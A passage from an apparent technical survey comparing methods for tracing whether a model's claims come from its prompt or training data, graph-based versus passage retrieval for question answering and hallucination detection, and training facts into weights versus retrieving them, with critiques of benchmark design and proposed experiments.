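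Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's internal state with and without a document in the prompt to predict whether the document was in the training data. Their AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95 on nine models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on how probable the model finds the text. But the documents assumed to be in the training data were from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the age of the text may have contributed to these scores. The signal largely disappeared on another benchmark, MIMIR. Yu and colleagues stress that a correct prediction shows only that the model could have used its memory, not that it did so for a particular answer.

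### Graphs of the model's own computation

The graphs in earlier sections represent documents or facts. Two other detectors build a graph from the calculations that produced the answer.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) presents CHARM, which represents the prompt and answer as a graph. Each token is a node, and an edge joins two tokens if the later one's attention to the earlier one exceeds a small threshold. The edge carries the attention scores from every layer and head. A graph neural network passes this information along the edges and estimates whether each token of the answer is part of a hallucination.

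CHARM generalizes a simpler method, Lookback Lens, which calculates for each head

*P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the average attention to the prompt and *R* the average attention to the answer so far. A low value suggests that the model is continuing its own text instead of using the source. Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can approximate this ratio as closely as desired, and it can also learn patterns that the ratio misses.

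| AUROC | Answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.748 | 0.754 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.719 | 0.744 |
| Best probe on activations | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| CHARM trained on the other dataset | 0.655 | 0.641 |

Removing the edges lowered CHARM's AUROC to 0.708 on the summaries, but only from 0.817 to 0.806 on a set of math problems. The last row of the table shows that much of what CHARM learns is specific to one kind of text. Its training labels also mark errors rather than sources, so it can flag a phrase that looks unsupported without identifying the passage it came from. GGA, which measures attention to a path in a knowledge graph, has a similar limitation because attention to a fact doesn't prove that the fact affected the answer.

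Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, try to get closer to identifying what caused the model to generate a claim. Their method, SIRG, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score for a generated token and works back through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs, keeping the total the same, until every earlier token has a share.

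SIRG then combines these shares into links between sentences or similar fragments. If *E*ₐ is the set of content words in an answer fragment *a*, and *r*(*e*, *w*) is the share of word *e* that comes from an earlier word *w*, the link from a fragment *s* to *a* has the weight

*W*(*a*, *s*) = max over *w* in *s* of (1/|*E*ₐ|) Σ over *e* in *E*ₐ of *r*(*e*, *w*)

Leaving out words such as "the" reduces noise, and taking the maximum prevents a long source sentence from diluting one important word. SIRG keeps the strongest links and uses a version of AlignScore trained for this task to check each answer fragment against the fragments it drew on. SIRG flags the answer if too many fragments fail. Hu and colleagues observed that hallucinated fragments tend to draw more on the model's own earlier text and less on the source.

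SIRG's links were tested on 100 samples by restoring or removing fragments in order of relevance. The fragments that SIRG ranked highest changed the model's output most, and the ranking clearly beat a random order. This is better evidence that the links are causal than CHARM has, though a random order is an easy baseline to beat.

The detection results are harder to interpret because they may compare two different measures. On RAGTruth, a set of labeled RAG answers, SIRG had an F1 of 76.6% for answers from Llama 7B and 81.8% for those from Llama 13B, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for the best earlier method. SIRG's F1 appears to be for recognizing correct answers, because the discussion of its threshold refers to recall "for correct samples". But the recall figures for several baselines match whole numbers out of the 399 hallucinated answers from Llama 13B, which suggests that those baselines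 were scored on recognizing hallucinations. Approving every answer would give an F1 for correct answers of about 65% on the first set and 75% on the second, so SIRG's gain over using no detector would be roughly 11 and 7 points.

SIRG also shows how the two sides of the dispute can conflict. It checks a claim only against the fragments that the model seems to have used. If the model generated a fact from memory and the source states it in a different fragment, SIRG may flag the claim, which an auditor would consider a false alarm.

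### Matching the answer to training data

If a claim came from the model's memory, its origin is somewhere in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all the training data of the open OLMo models, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for any part of an answer, the program finds where that part would fall in the list and compares it with the entries on either side.

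OLMoTrace keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 458 tokens. When a model generated "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and gave the address of a page containing them. A language model rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 out of 3 on average.

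Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as either causes of an answer or evidence for it. A document caused the answer only if the model would have answered differently without it, and *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes finding such documents as the aim of training-data attribution. If thousands of pages contain the Space Needle's date, deleting any one of them probably wouldn't change the answer. The model may also have learned the date from a page with different wording. A match doesn't guarantee support either, since a page could quote a sentence to deny it.

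Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each changed name breaks the match.

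Other methods estimate influence from the gradients that training examples produce. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its method, TrackStar, found influential examples better than earlier gradient methods, but keyword search was still better at finding documents that state the fact. Part of the reason may be that the test favors shared wording. *DATE-LM* (2025) tries to remove this bias by changing names in the documents, such as Microsoft to Google. But documents that don't state a fact can also influence whether a model generates it. As models improved, the influential documents overlapped more with the documents that state the fact.

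Different attribution methods can lead to different conclusions, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim of influence they want to make. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that counts of phrases that matched the training data were weak predictors of hallucination by themselves, though they added some information to the model's token probabilities.

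### What each method needs

| Method | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Support check | Answer and source text | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Planting test | Ability to edit the prompt and run the model again | Whether a copied phrase attracts the citation |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer, for 32 or more altered prompts | Influence of each source sentence |
| AT2 | Attention weights, plus removals for training | Influence of each source sentence |
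| Probe | Internal activations and a new classifier for each model | "Context" or "memory" |
| CHARM | Attention weights and labeled errors | Probability of hallucination |
| SIRG | Weights, gradients and labeled errors | Fragments used and a verdict |
| OLMoTrace | The full training data | Documents with the same wording |

An outsider studying a closed commercial model can use the first two methods, and can also use ContextCite if the provider reports the probabilities it requires. The other methods require the developer's help or an open model. OLMoTrace doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the training data, which few organizations publish. It also doesn't show whether a model took a phrase from that data or from the prompt, and the methods that work on the prompt can't identify a training document.

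### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies controls both possible sources of the same claim. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) shows how to control one of them, by training a model on invented facts so that researchers know which examples taught each one. A fuller experiment would train two copies of a model, only one of them on the invented facts, and question both with and without a passage that states the fact. The results for one fact might look like this, with invented probabilities of the correct answer:

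| | Passage in prompt | No passage |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in training data | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Fact not in training data | 0.97 | 0.02 |

In this example, either the passage or memory is enough for the first model to answer. A removal test would attribute almost none of the first model's answer to the passage, although the second model depends on it completely. The first model's answer may not have a single true origin. A good method should report that both sources were available and neither was necessary, which a probe that outputs only "context" or "memory" can't do.

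Injecting facts late in training would reduce the compute needed for this direct test. Running it on ordinary knowledge would mean repeating much of the original training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which looks for the kinds of training documents behind certain harmful behaviors, left out the test because it required too much compute.

The practical side of the dispute needs a second step, in which researchers would collect answers that the passage supports, record where each method traces them, then change the fact in the passage, for example from Dr Rao to Dr Patel, and ask again. Wallat and colleagues name a similar condition for a faithful citation but didn't test it. If answers traced to memory keep the old name much more often than the others, origin predicts errors that a support check can't. As a simple baseline, researchers should also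 ask the original question without the passage. A model that still names Dr Rao has the fact in memory, and this test doesn't require access to its weights. If the baseline predicts the stale answers as well as a probe or an internal graph does, there would be little reason to use the more complicated methods for this purpose.

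## Whether graphs do better than plain text at inference

A checker has to find text that supports a claim, whichever source the model used. A graph built from the documents might lead to evidence that an ordinary search misses, or it might only add computation and lose details. Researchers can test this by comparing a system that uses a graph with one that doesn't, giving both the same documents and model. They have often made this comparison for retrieval, where a system fetches text to answer a question, but rarely for hallucination detection.

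### How GraphRAG builds and searches its graph

Ordinary RAG splits documents into passages and retrieves those whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Suppose one document says "Dr Rao directs the clinic", another says "Dr Rao was born in Pune", and the user asks where the clinic's director was born. The sentence about Pune mentions neither the clinic nor a director, so the search may rank it below many passages about the clinic. In a graph, both sentences attach to the node "Dr Rao".

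Microsoft's GraphRAG, one of the systems that VeriTrail traced, builds such a graph and writes a report on each community of related entities. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework*, explain that the Leiden clustering algorithm forms the communities, with smaller ones inside larger ones. The system can search in two ways. Local search finds the entities most similar to the question and fetches their descriptions, their relations, the related passages and the reports on their communities. Global search is for broad questions, such as what a collection's main themes are. A language model reads every community report down to a chosen level, writes a partial answer from each and scores it. The highest-scoring partial answers go into the final prompt.

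Tuora, Galiński and colleagues (2026), in *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG*, compare this with HippoRAG2, which searches its graph with an algorithm called personalized PageRank. The algorithm spreads a score outward from the entities that best match the question. If *s* holds the starting weights and *W* divides each node's score equally among its neighbors, the final scores *r* satisfy

*r* = α*s* + (1 − α)*Wr*

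where α is the share of the score that returns to the start at each step. Suppose the clinic links to Dr Rao, Dr Rao links to Pune, α is 0.5 and all the starting weight is on the clinic. The scores are then 7/12 for the clinic, 4/12 for Dr Rao and 1/12 for Pune. Pune gets a score although the question never mentions it, while an entity with no connection to the clinic gets none. Passages are nodes too, so HippoRAG2 can rank them this way and give the model the original text.

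That difference matters for tracing because much of what Microsoft's GraphRAG puts in the prompt is text that a model wrote, including the community reports, where VeriTrail found the largest share of errors.

### The same documents with and without a graph

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, gave every method the same passages, embedding model and answering model. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, most of which need one fact. HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG mostly require several. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B:

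| Method | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 68.2 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 65.4 | 64.6 | 71.2 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 55.1 | 47.0 | 65.7 |
| Triples with their source text | 53.9 | 48.8 | 54.6 |
| Triples only | 28.5 | 30.7 | 51.0 |

Local search did slightly worse than passages on single facts, about the same on HotpotQA, and 5.4 points better on MultiHop-RAG. Triples did badly throughout, largely because extraction had lost so much information. The graphs contained about two-thirds of the entities named in the answers. On Natural Questions, the retrieved triples included the correct answer 32% of the time, compared with 87% for passages.

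*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites this comparison as showing that GraphRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions is 13.4% lower. The original results don't support that wording, because Han and colleagues measured precision, recall and F1 on this dataset, not accuracy. Local search trailed passages by only 1.8 points of F1 with Llama 8B and 2.7 with Llama 70B. The 13.4 figure seems to be the gap in percentage points between the precision of passages (74.55%) and of global search (61.15%) with the larger model, and global search isn't meant for such questions.

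The 5.4-point lead on MultiHop-RAG also needs a correction, because local search gave the model 9,770 tokens of retrieved text per question and the passage search gave it 3,631. Han and colleagues ran the passage search again with enough passages to match:

| Type of question | Passages | Passages, matched length | GraphRAG, local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify something that several articles describe | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
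| Compare articles | 56.3% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Put events in order | 25.7% | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Unanswerable | 91.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Overall | 65.8% | 71.0% | 71.2% |

The graph's overall lead shrinks to 0.2 points, so nearly all of it came from giving the model more text. Han and colleagues conclude that length alone can't explain the differences. The results support this for questions about the order of events, where the graph still leads by 5.3 points, but not for the overall score.

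A better graph might improve the results. When GPT-4o rather than GPT-4o mini extracted the entities and relations, local search reached 75.1%. But when Llama 8B wrote the answers, the better graph made almost no difference (68.7% against 69.0%).

For unanswerable questions, which are especially relevant to hallucination, the correct response was to say that the documents didn't contain enough information. Llama 70B did this for 91.4% of them when given passages, but for only 14.0% when given the output of global search. With local search, the better graph lowered the rate from 88.7% to 81.1%. One possible reason is that a summary of a related topic looks enough like evidence to prompt an answer.

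### Easy and hard questions

Xiang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks test graphs poorly because their "multi-hop" questions only require a model to look up a few facts in sequence. They wrote questions about old novels and medical guidelines at four levels of difficulty and had GPT-4o mini answer them. One fact question required the model to name the region of France that contains Mont St. Michel, and a creative one required it to rewrite a scene from a novel as a newspaper article. Each cell gives the accuracy for novels, then for medicine.

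| Task | Passages, reranked | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact | 60.9 / 64.7 | 60.1 / 66.3 | 49.3 / 38.6 |
| Reason across passages | 42.9 / 58.6 | 53.4 / 62.0 | 50.9 / 47.0 |
| Summarize | 51.3 / 65.8 | 64.1 / 63.1 | 64.4 / 41.9 |
| Write creatively | 38.3 / 60.6 | 48.3 / 68.1 | 39.1 / 53.1 |

HippoRAG2's lead of more than 10 points on reasoning about novels is some of the best evidence for graphs. Extra text doesn't explain this lead, since HippoRAG2 used about 1,000 tokens per question and the basic passage search used about 900. Microsoft's GraphRAG used nearly 39,000 tokens for local search, and it did worse than passage search at every level on the medical questions.

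The benchmark may favor graphs, though. To write the questions, Xiang and colleagues turned the texts into networks of entities and relations, then based each question on part of a network. A question built from a chain of relations suits a system that follows such chains.

Retrieving more of the evidence also doesn't guarantee a better answer. On the reasoning questions about novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the necessary evidence, against 64.5% for reranked passages, but its answers were less accurate (38.5% against 42.9%). *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) reports a similar gap between retrieval and answer quality on databases that mix text and relations, and attributes it partly to models paying less attention to some positions in a long prompt.

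### How the judge affects the result

Broad questions have no single correct answer, so researchers often ask a language model which of two answers is better. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* by comparing a graph method, LightRAG, with itself. One run won 90% of the comparisons because its answers were longer and always came first. In another test, with answers of about 200 tokens, a 25-token difference in length produced a gap of more than 50 points in win rate.

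To correct for this, Zeng and colleagues had the system with the shorter answer write a longer one. They showed each pair in both orders, allowed ties and repeated the whole comparison 25 times. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat plain passages on 66.7% of questions about agriculture textbooks. Under the new procedure, LightRAG won 39.1%, less often than plain passages did.

Bias doesn't account for the whole drop, since Zeng and colleagues also wrote new questions and allowed ties, which lower every win rate. But the change of winner is hard to dismiss, because the new questions came from a knowledge graph of the textbooks and, if they favor either side, probably favor the graphs. Another graph method, FastGraphRAG, still beat passages, by less than 10 points.

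Using a newer model as the judge doesn't restore global search's advantage. Han and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare summaries of meetings, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. GPT-5.4 rated global search's summaries more comprehensive than those made from passages in only 3% of comparisons, and more diverse in 57%. These summaries answered specific questions, whereas Microsoft's researchers originally found global search better on questions about a whole collection.

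### Which part of a graph method helps

Graph-based methods have quite different designs. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 12 of them in one framework and used Llama 3 8B to generate the answers. The table gives accuracy on four sets of questions and the average number of tokens per question on the last set.

| Method | MultihopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | PopQA | Tokens (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
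| No documents | 49.0% | 1.8% | 35.5% | 28.6% | 82 |
| Passages | 50.6% | 17.2% | 50.8% | 60.8% | 644 |
| RAPTOR | 56.1% | 24.1% | 55.3% | 62.5% | 1,188 |
| HippoRAG | 53.8% | 17.0% | 50.3% | 59.9% | 721 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 55.4% | 12.5% | 33.1% | 45.5% | 4,325 |
| ToG | 41.9% | 9.4% | not finished | 47.7% | 11,224 |

RAPTOR, the most accurate method here, groups similar passages, has a model summarize each group, then groups and summarizes the summaries to form a tree. It uses no entities or relations, so its success suggests that summaries can help without links between facts. ToG, which retrieves entities and relations but no passages, did worse than plain passages on every set it finished.

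RAPTOR doesn't always do better than passages either. It did worse on reasoning about novels in the tests by Xiang and colleagues, and on MuSiQue in the tests by Tuora and colleagues.

Tuora and colleagues at Samsung come closer to isolating the effect of the links. Their system, UnWeaver, extracts entities with descriptions but stores no relations between them. It finds the entities that best match a question, and each match counts as a vote for the passages that mention it. When they replaced the vote with personalized PageRank, which spreads scores through the graph, performance fell on all four datasets, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. A graph that also linked entities to one another might have done better.

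### Newer models and agents that search

The same paper compares several methods using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI. A model splits each answer and its reference into claims, and an F1 score measures how well the claims agree.

| Dataset | No documents | Passages | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 21.4 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 30.9 |
| eManual | 17.9 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 34.2 |
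| Tech-QA | 20.5 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| MuSiQue | 14.8 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 13.5 |

MuSiQue is the only one of these datasets designed to require several facts, and HippoRAG2 leads on it by 1.9 points. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored lower than the model did with no documents. But the model scored only 21.8 on MuSiQue even when it received exactly the right passages, so better retrieval of any kind could have helped only a little.

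Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* that graphs remain important for questions that need several facts, even when a model can search repeatedly. Such a model can connect facts without a graph by looking up who directs the clinic, reading "Dr Rao", and then searching for Dr Rao's birthplace. They tested plain text and five kinds of graph, and on these questions the best graph beat plain text by an average of 27.2 points with a single search and 26.6 points with repeated searches.

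The comparison is seriously flawed because the two systems searched different documents. The plain-text system searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while Fan and colleagues built the graphs from the texts supplied with each question, a much smaller collection chosen to contain the answer. On HotpotQA, the graph led by 27.7 points with a single search. When Han and colleagues used the same documents for both systems, the graph led by less than 2 points.

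Comparing each system with itself avoids this problem. One agent raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 19.0% to 38.2% with plain text, and from 46.7% to 58.6% with the best graph. But on MuSiQue the same agent lowered accuracy with plain text from 21.0% to 13.3%, so repeated searching isn't a dependable substitute for a graph. These agents used a model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might plan its searches better.

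Other work from 2026 favors simpler retrieval. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* found that an agent with a few specialized tools consistently did better than GraphRAG. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* tested how well systems rank the exact passage that contains the evidence, which is close to what a claim checker needs. Combining keyword and embedding search worked significantly better than graph search, and adding an agent to the graph search made it slightly worse.

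### What a graph costs

Fan and colleagues measured the cost of building each graph with GPT-4o mini. For every million tokens of text, Microsoft's GraphRAG cost $13.19, RAPTOR $6.38 and HippoRAG2 $2.85. These costs are roughly the same as having a frontier model read the text once, at the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier for GPT-6 Astra. Building a graph therefore soon becomes cheaper than rereading a whole book for every claim. But a passage search needs no language model to build its index, so a graph must give better results than passage search to justify its extra cost.

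Searching a graph can take more computation than building it. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, global search over a collection of news articles took nearly nine minutes and 354,000 tokens per question, compared with nine seconds and 1,680 tokens for retrieving passages. They reduced global search to 3,784 tokens by first using embeddings to select the most relevant reports and passages. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred this version's answers.

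Shortening the prompt hurts some graph methods more than others. *LiteRAG* (2026) limited each method to about 2,000 tokens of context. Answer quality fell by 16.1% for one version of LightRAG and 4.0% for GraphRAG's local search, but by only 2.1% for LinearRAG, which doesn't extract relations.

Graphs can also be built more cheaply. *Geometric Gain Graph* (2026) builds its graph from embeddings without a language model and reports an average F1 of 66.5, against 64.5 for HippoRAG2. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) concludes that searches without a graph may be more practical on a tight budget. However, those searches gave lower-quality answers on UltraDomain, the textbook collection that Zeng and colleagues also used.

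### What carries over to detection

The detection results show a similar pattern. GraphEval's triples helped mainly with longer summaries, GraphCheck's gain may have come partly from training, and HalluGraph relied mostly on matching names. When evidence was selected using embeddings, VeriTrail's tracing did better than plain retrieval on news but not on books.

In both fields, graphs seem most useful when the evidence is scattered, and they add little when one passage is enough. Replacing the text with triples loses information, so the better retrieval systems use the graph to find passages and then pass them to the model. A detector could likewise use links between entities to gather passages from page 3 and page 250 of the clinic's history, then give the original wording to the verifier.

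Graphs may help less with detecting hallucinations than with answering questions. The claim "The clinic's director was born in Pune" mentions Pune, while the question "Where was the clinic's director born?" doesn't, so a plain text search for the claim is more likely to find the sentence about Dr Rao's birthplace. The sentence that identifies Dr Rao as the director shares "clinic" and "director" with the claim, so the search may find both sentences without a graph.

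### A fair test for detection

No experiment covered here gives one verifier the same claims and the same token budget, and changes only the form of the evidence. Such a test would need three versions:

| Version | What the verifier reads |
|---|---|
| Passages | The original text |
| Sentences | The same text, rewritten as self-contained sentences |
| Triples | The same text, converted to triples |

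The same search method would rank the passages for every version, and the same language model would write both the sentences and the triples. The claims should stay whole in every version. The change in balanced accuracy from passages to sentences would then measure the effect of splitting up the evidence, and the change from sentences to triples would measure the effect of the triple format.

With a fixed budget of, say, 2,000 tokens, the prompt would fit triples from more passages than plain text would allow. That advantage should count, but researchers should also test both formats on the same passages, to see how much the conversion to triples loses when it doesn't bring in extra evidence.

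Neither run would show whether following links helps find the evidence. *TAGGRAPH* (2026), which studies how agents search their stored notes, has a suitable design for testing this. It compares graph search with keyword search over the same extracted notes, so only the search method differs. For detection, one system would follow links from the entities in the claim and another would use ordinary search. Both would pass original sentences to the verifier.

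The claims should come from long documents and contain errors models made naturally. People should label each claim against the full text, not extracted triples. The set should include claims whose evidence is in separate places and false combinations of true facts, such as the clinic's move to Bradford in 2019. Researchers should set a separate threshold for each version using claims outside this set, since a change of format can make a verifier stricter without making it more accurate.

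The test would also have to be large. Suppose two versions lead to different verdicts on 10% of the claims. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.1/*n*), or 1 percentage point for *n* = 1,000 claims, so a real gain of 2 points would be barely detectable. Since the main question is about scattered evidence, the test would need about 1,000 claims of that kind alone, and more if few of them were unsupported.

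## Whether a graph at inference does better than knowledge stored in the weights

Passages and triples are both stored outside the model. A developer could instead train the facts into the model's weights and prompt it with only the question.

The best argument for storing knowledge in the weights is that a search may miss the right passage or return a wrong one that misleads the model. A model that has learned the facts needs no index and processes a shorter prompt. In principle, it can also combine any two facts it has learned, including two that no single search would return together.

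The best argument for storing knowledge outside the weights is that people can control what is in the store. When a fact changes, such as Dr Patel replacing Dr Rao, someone edits one entry and the next answer can use it. Anyone can also inspect, delete or cite entries. A correct answer from the weights doesn't come with a link to its source, so moving facts into the weights can make a system more accurate but less traceable.

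### How developers train graph facts into a model

In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained Google's T5 models on Wikidata triples. They hid the subject or object of each triple and had the model fill it in. Given "Pulp Fiction, award received", for example, the model had to supply "Palme d'Or". Half of the training material was ordinary web text, to preserve the model's general language ability. Training on triples worked about as well as training on sentences written from the same triples.

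The clearest results come from a smaller graph of 134,741 film facts, which a model with 800 million parameters should be able to memorize. The table gives the percentage of questions answered exactly right.

| Facts needed per question | Original model | More web text | Triples and web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.5 | 23.5 | 71.5 |
| Two | 32.7 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Three | 42.3 | 39.7 | 43.4 |

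The model learned single facts but barely improved at combining them. It is old and small, but the result shows that storing two facts in the same weights doesn't ensure that the model can connect them.

Training can also overwrite what a model already knows. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *InfuserKI*, tried to prevent this when adding facts from UMLS, a large medical knowledge graph, to Llama 2 7B. They first used multiple-choice questions to find facts that the model didn't know. They then trained small extra networks, called adapters, alongside the original layers, with a gate *r* between 0 and 1 that controls how much each adapter contributes:

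layer output = *r* · adapter output + original output

The gate should be high for unfamiliar facts and low for familiar ones. After training on 2,500 triples, the model still correctly answered 99% of the questions it could answer before, compared with 80% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

InfuserKI also beat two simple retrieval baselines on medical facts. Its F1 was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for keyword search over the training statements, 0.37 for Google results and 0.40 for the original model. But it had been trained on questions made from these triples, while the baselines used the original model without that training. Training on ten times as many triples left its score on PubMedQA, a separate set of medical questions, unchanged at 0.58. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how to answer medical questions rather than from the facts themselves.

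The same uncertainty applies to more recent work. In *What Survives a Loop*, Peng and Decker (2026) turned facts from a commonsense graph into multiple-choice questions with five options, such as "What can a bird do?" with "fly" as the answer. Training on these questions raised the scores of all 14 models they tested on a commonsense exam, by between 0.2 and 18 percentage points, and the models didn't need the graph when answering. The exam also uses five-option questions, so the training gave the models practice with the format as well as knowledge.

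For more complex knowledge, the form of the training text matters. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, used 36 new documents: computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They had a language model rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page, and they call these versions "auxiliary views". They then resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the amount of text about each document the same in every condition.

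| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

These are scores on multiple-choice questions. The auxiliary views worked best, even though they contained the exact answers less often than the originals did. The model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about stated facts. The method also makes tracing harder, because the model may have learned a fact from a textbook chapter that another model wrote.

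### The same facts in the weights and in a text index

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, compared the two approaches on the same facts. Their training method works on models that developers have compressed to 4 bits per weight. Such a file stores each weight as one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale that it shares with nearby weights. Many slightly different values round to the same level, so a weight can move a little without changing the stored file. The method sets each weight to

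*w* = *ŵ* + *M* · tanh(*s* · *x*)

where *ŵ* is the stored value, *M* is the distance to the nearer edge of the rounding interval, *s* is a constant and *x* comes from two small trained matrices. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its interval. Rounding the updated weights gives back the original file, and deleting the update restores the original model. A developer can therefore tell exactly which update a model is using, but not which fact in it produced an answer.

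The test used 2,000 obscure facts from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. Liu and colleagues stated each fact in three sentences and trained the model on them. For retrieval, they indexed the same sentences as text, rather than as a graph, along with 200,000 unrelated paragraphs. In a second version, they put each sentence in the middle of one of the unrelated paragraphs, as might happen when a system cuts long documents into chunks. The table gives the percentage of questions that models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters answered correctly.

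| Source of the facts | 1.7B, clean index | 1.7B, chunked | 4B, clean index | 4B, chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's memory | 15.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Trained into the weights | 81.8 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Keyword search, five results | 97.7 | 73.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 |
| Embedding search, five results | 98.7 | 40.5 | 98.9 | 41.6 |
| Correct text supplied | 98.4 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
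| Weights and keyword search | 97.2 | 81.4 | 99.0 | 92.1 |

With a clean index, retrieval scored higher than knowledge stored in the weights, by as much as 17 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 9 points at 4 billion. With the chunked index, knowledge stored in the weights scored higher. Nearly all of retrieval's shortfall came from the search, since the models still answered about 98% of the questions when they received the right chunks.

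The chunked test is unfair to retrieval, though, because the search had to find facts buried in unrelated text, while the model had trained on the clean sentences. A fairer test would also train the model on the chunks. Alternatively, a developer who can extract clean sentences for training could put those sentences in the index.

With the larger model, using both sources worked best, but only if the search returned enough text. Adding retrieval with a single result from the chunked index lowered the 4B model's score from 89.8% to 85.4%, because a wrong chunk sometimes overrode a correct answer stored in its weights.

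Answering from the weights used a 75-token prompt, compared with 397 tokens for five keyword results from the clean index. In this experiment, however, the 4B model took longer with the trained-in facts (0.72 seconds per question) than with retrieval (0.33 seconds). The delay comes from applying the update separately, a step that ordinary fine-tuning avoids.

Liu and colleagues also tested questions that require two facts about a drug: which condition it treats and which ingredient it contains. Adding the unrelated paragraphs lowered keyword search from 86% to 68%, while the trained model with one retrieved sentence got 96%. That result may not show that the model can combine facts from its weights with facts from the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that 324 of the 432 medical sentences in their material named the condition and the ingredient together, so the model could have learned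 the answer as a single fact. To address this, they added a training sentence for each drug, which wouldn't remove the shortcut if the old sentences remained.

### One medical graph used both ways

*Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing a graph used at inference with knowledge stored in the weights. Klila, Souihi and colleagues built a graph of 34.2 million relations from UMLS. They turned it into a training text of about 100 million words for two older models, BERT and BioBERT, and gave retrieved parts of the same graph to Llama 3 8B as context. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the graph's knowledge was added.

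| Model | Use of the graph | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Training | 50.7% → 53.0% | 66.6% → 71.6% |
| BioBERT | Training | 52.8% → 54.2% | 79.7% → 75.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Context | 51.2% → 54.4% | 75.0% → 80.0% |

Klila and colleagues used the same graph for both approaches but different models, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how a model gets its knowledge, although they argue that it does. BERT gained as much on BioASQ from training as Llama did from context, while BioBERT, which had already trained on billions of words of medical text, got worse. The BioASQ test set has only 140 questions, so Llama's five-point gain amounts to seven more correct answers. Isolating the effect would require giving the same model the same facts, once through training and once in the prompt.

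A visible path isn't necessarily evidence for an answer. In one example, Llama was asked whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis. It answered "no" without the graph and "yes" with it, and "yes" was the reference answer. But the path in the prompt linked the drug and the disease only through a medical vocabulary that includes both terms, and it contained nothing about whether the drug works. The graph helps here because a reader can see this and reject the path as evidence.

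### Building a graph while answering

A system doesn't have to choose between the two sources in advance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, have a model build a small graph for each question:

1. The model extracts entities and relations from the question.
2. It adds triples from memory, moving outward up to three steps from those entities.
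3. It chooses a triple to correct or extend and searches Wikipedia and Google for evidence, up to five times.
4. It answers from the resulting graph.

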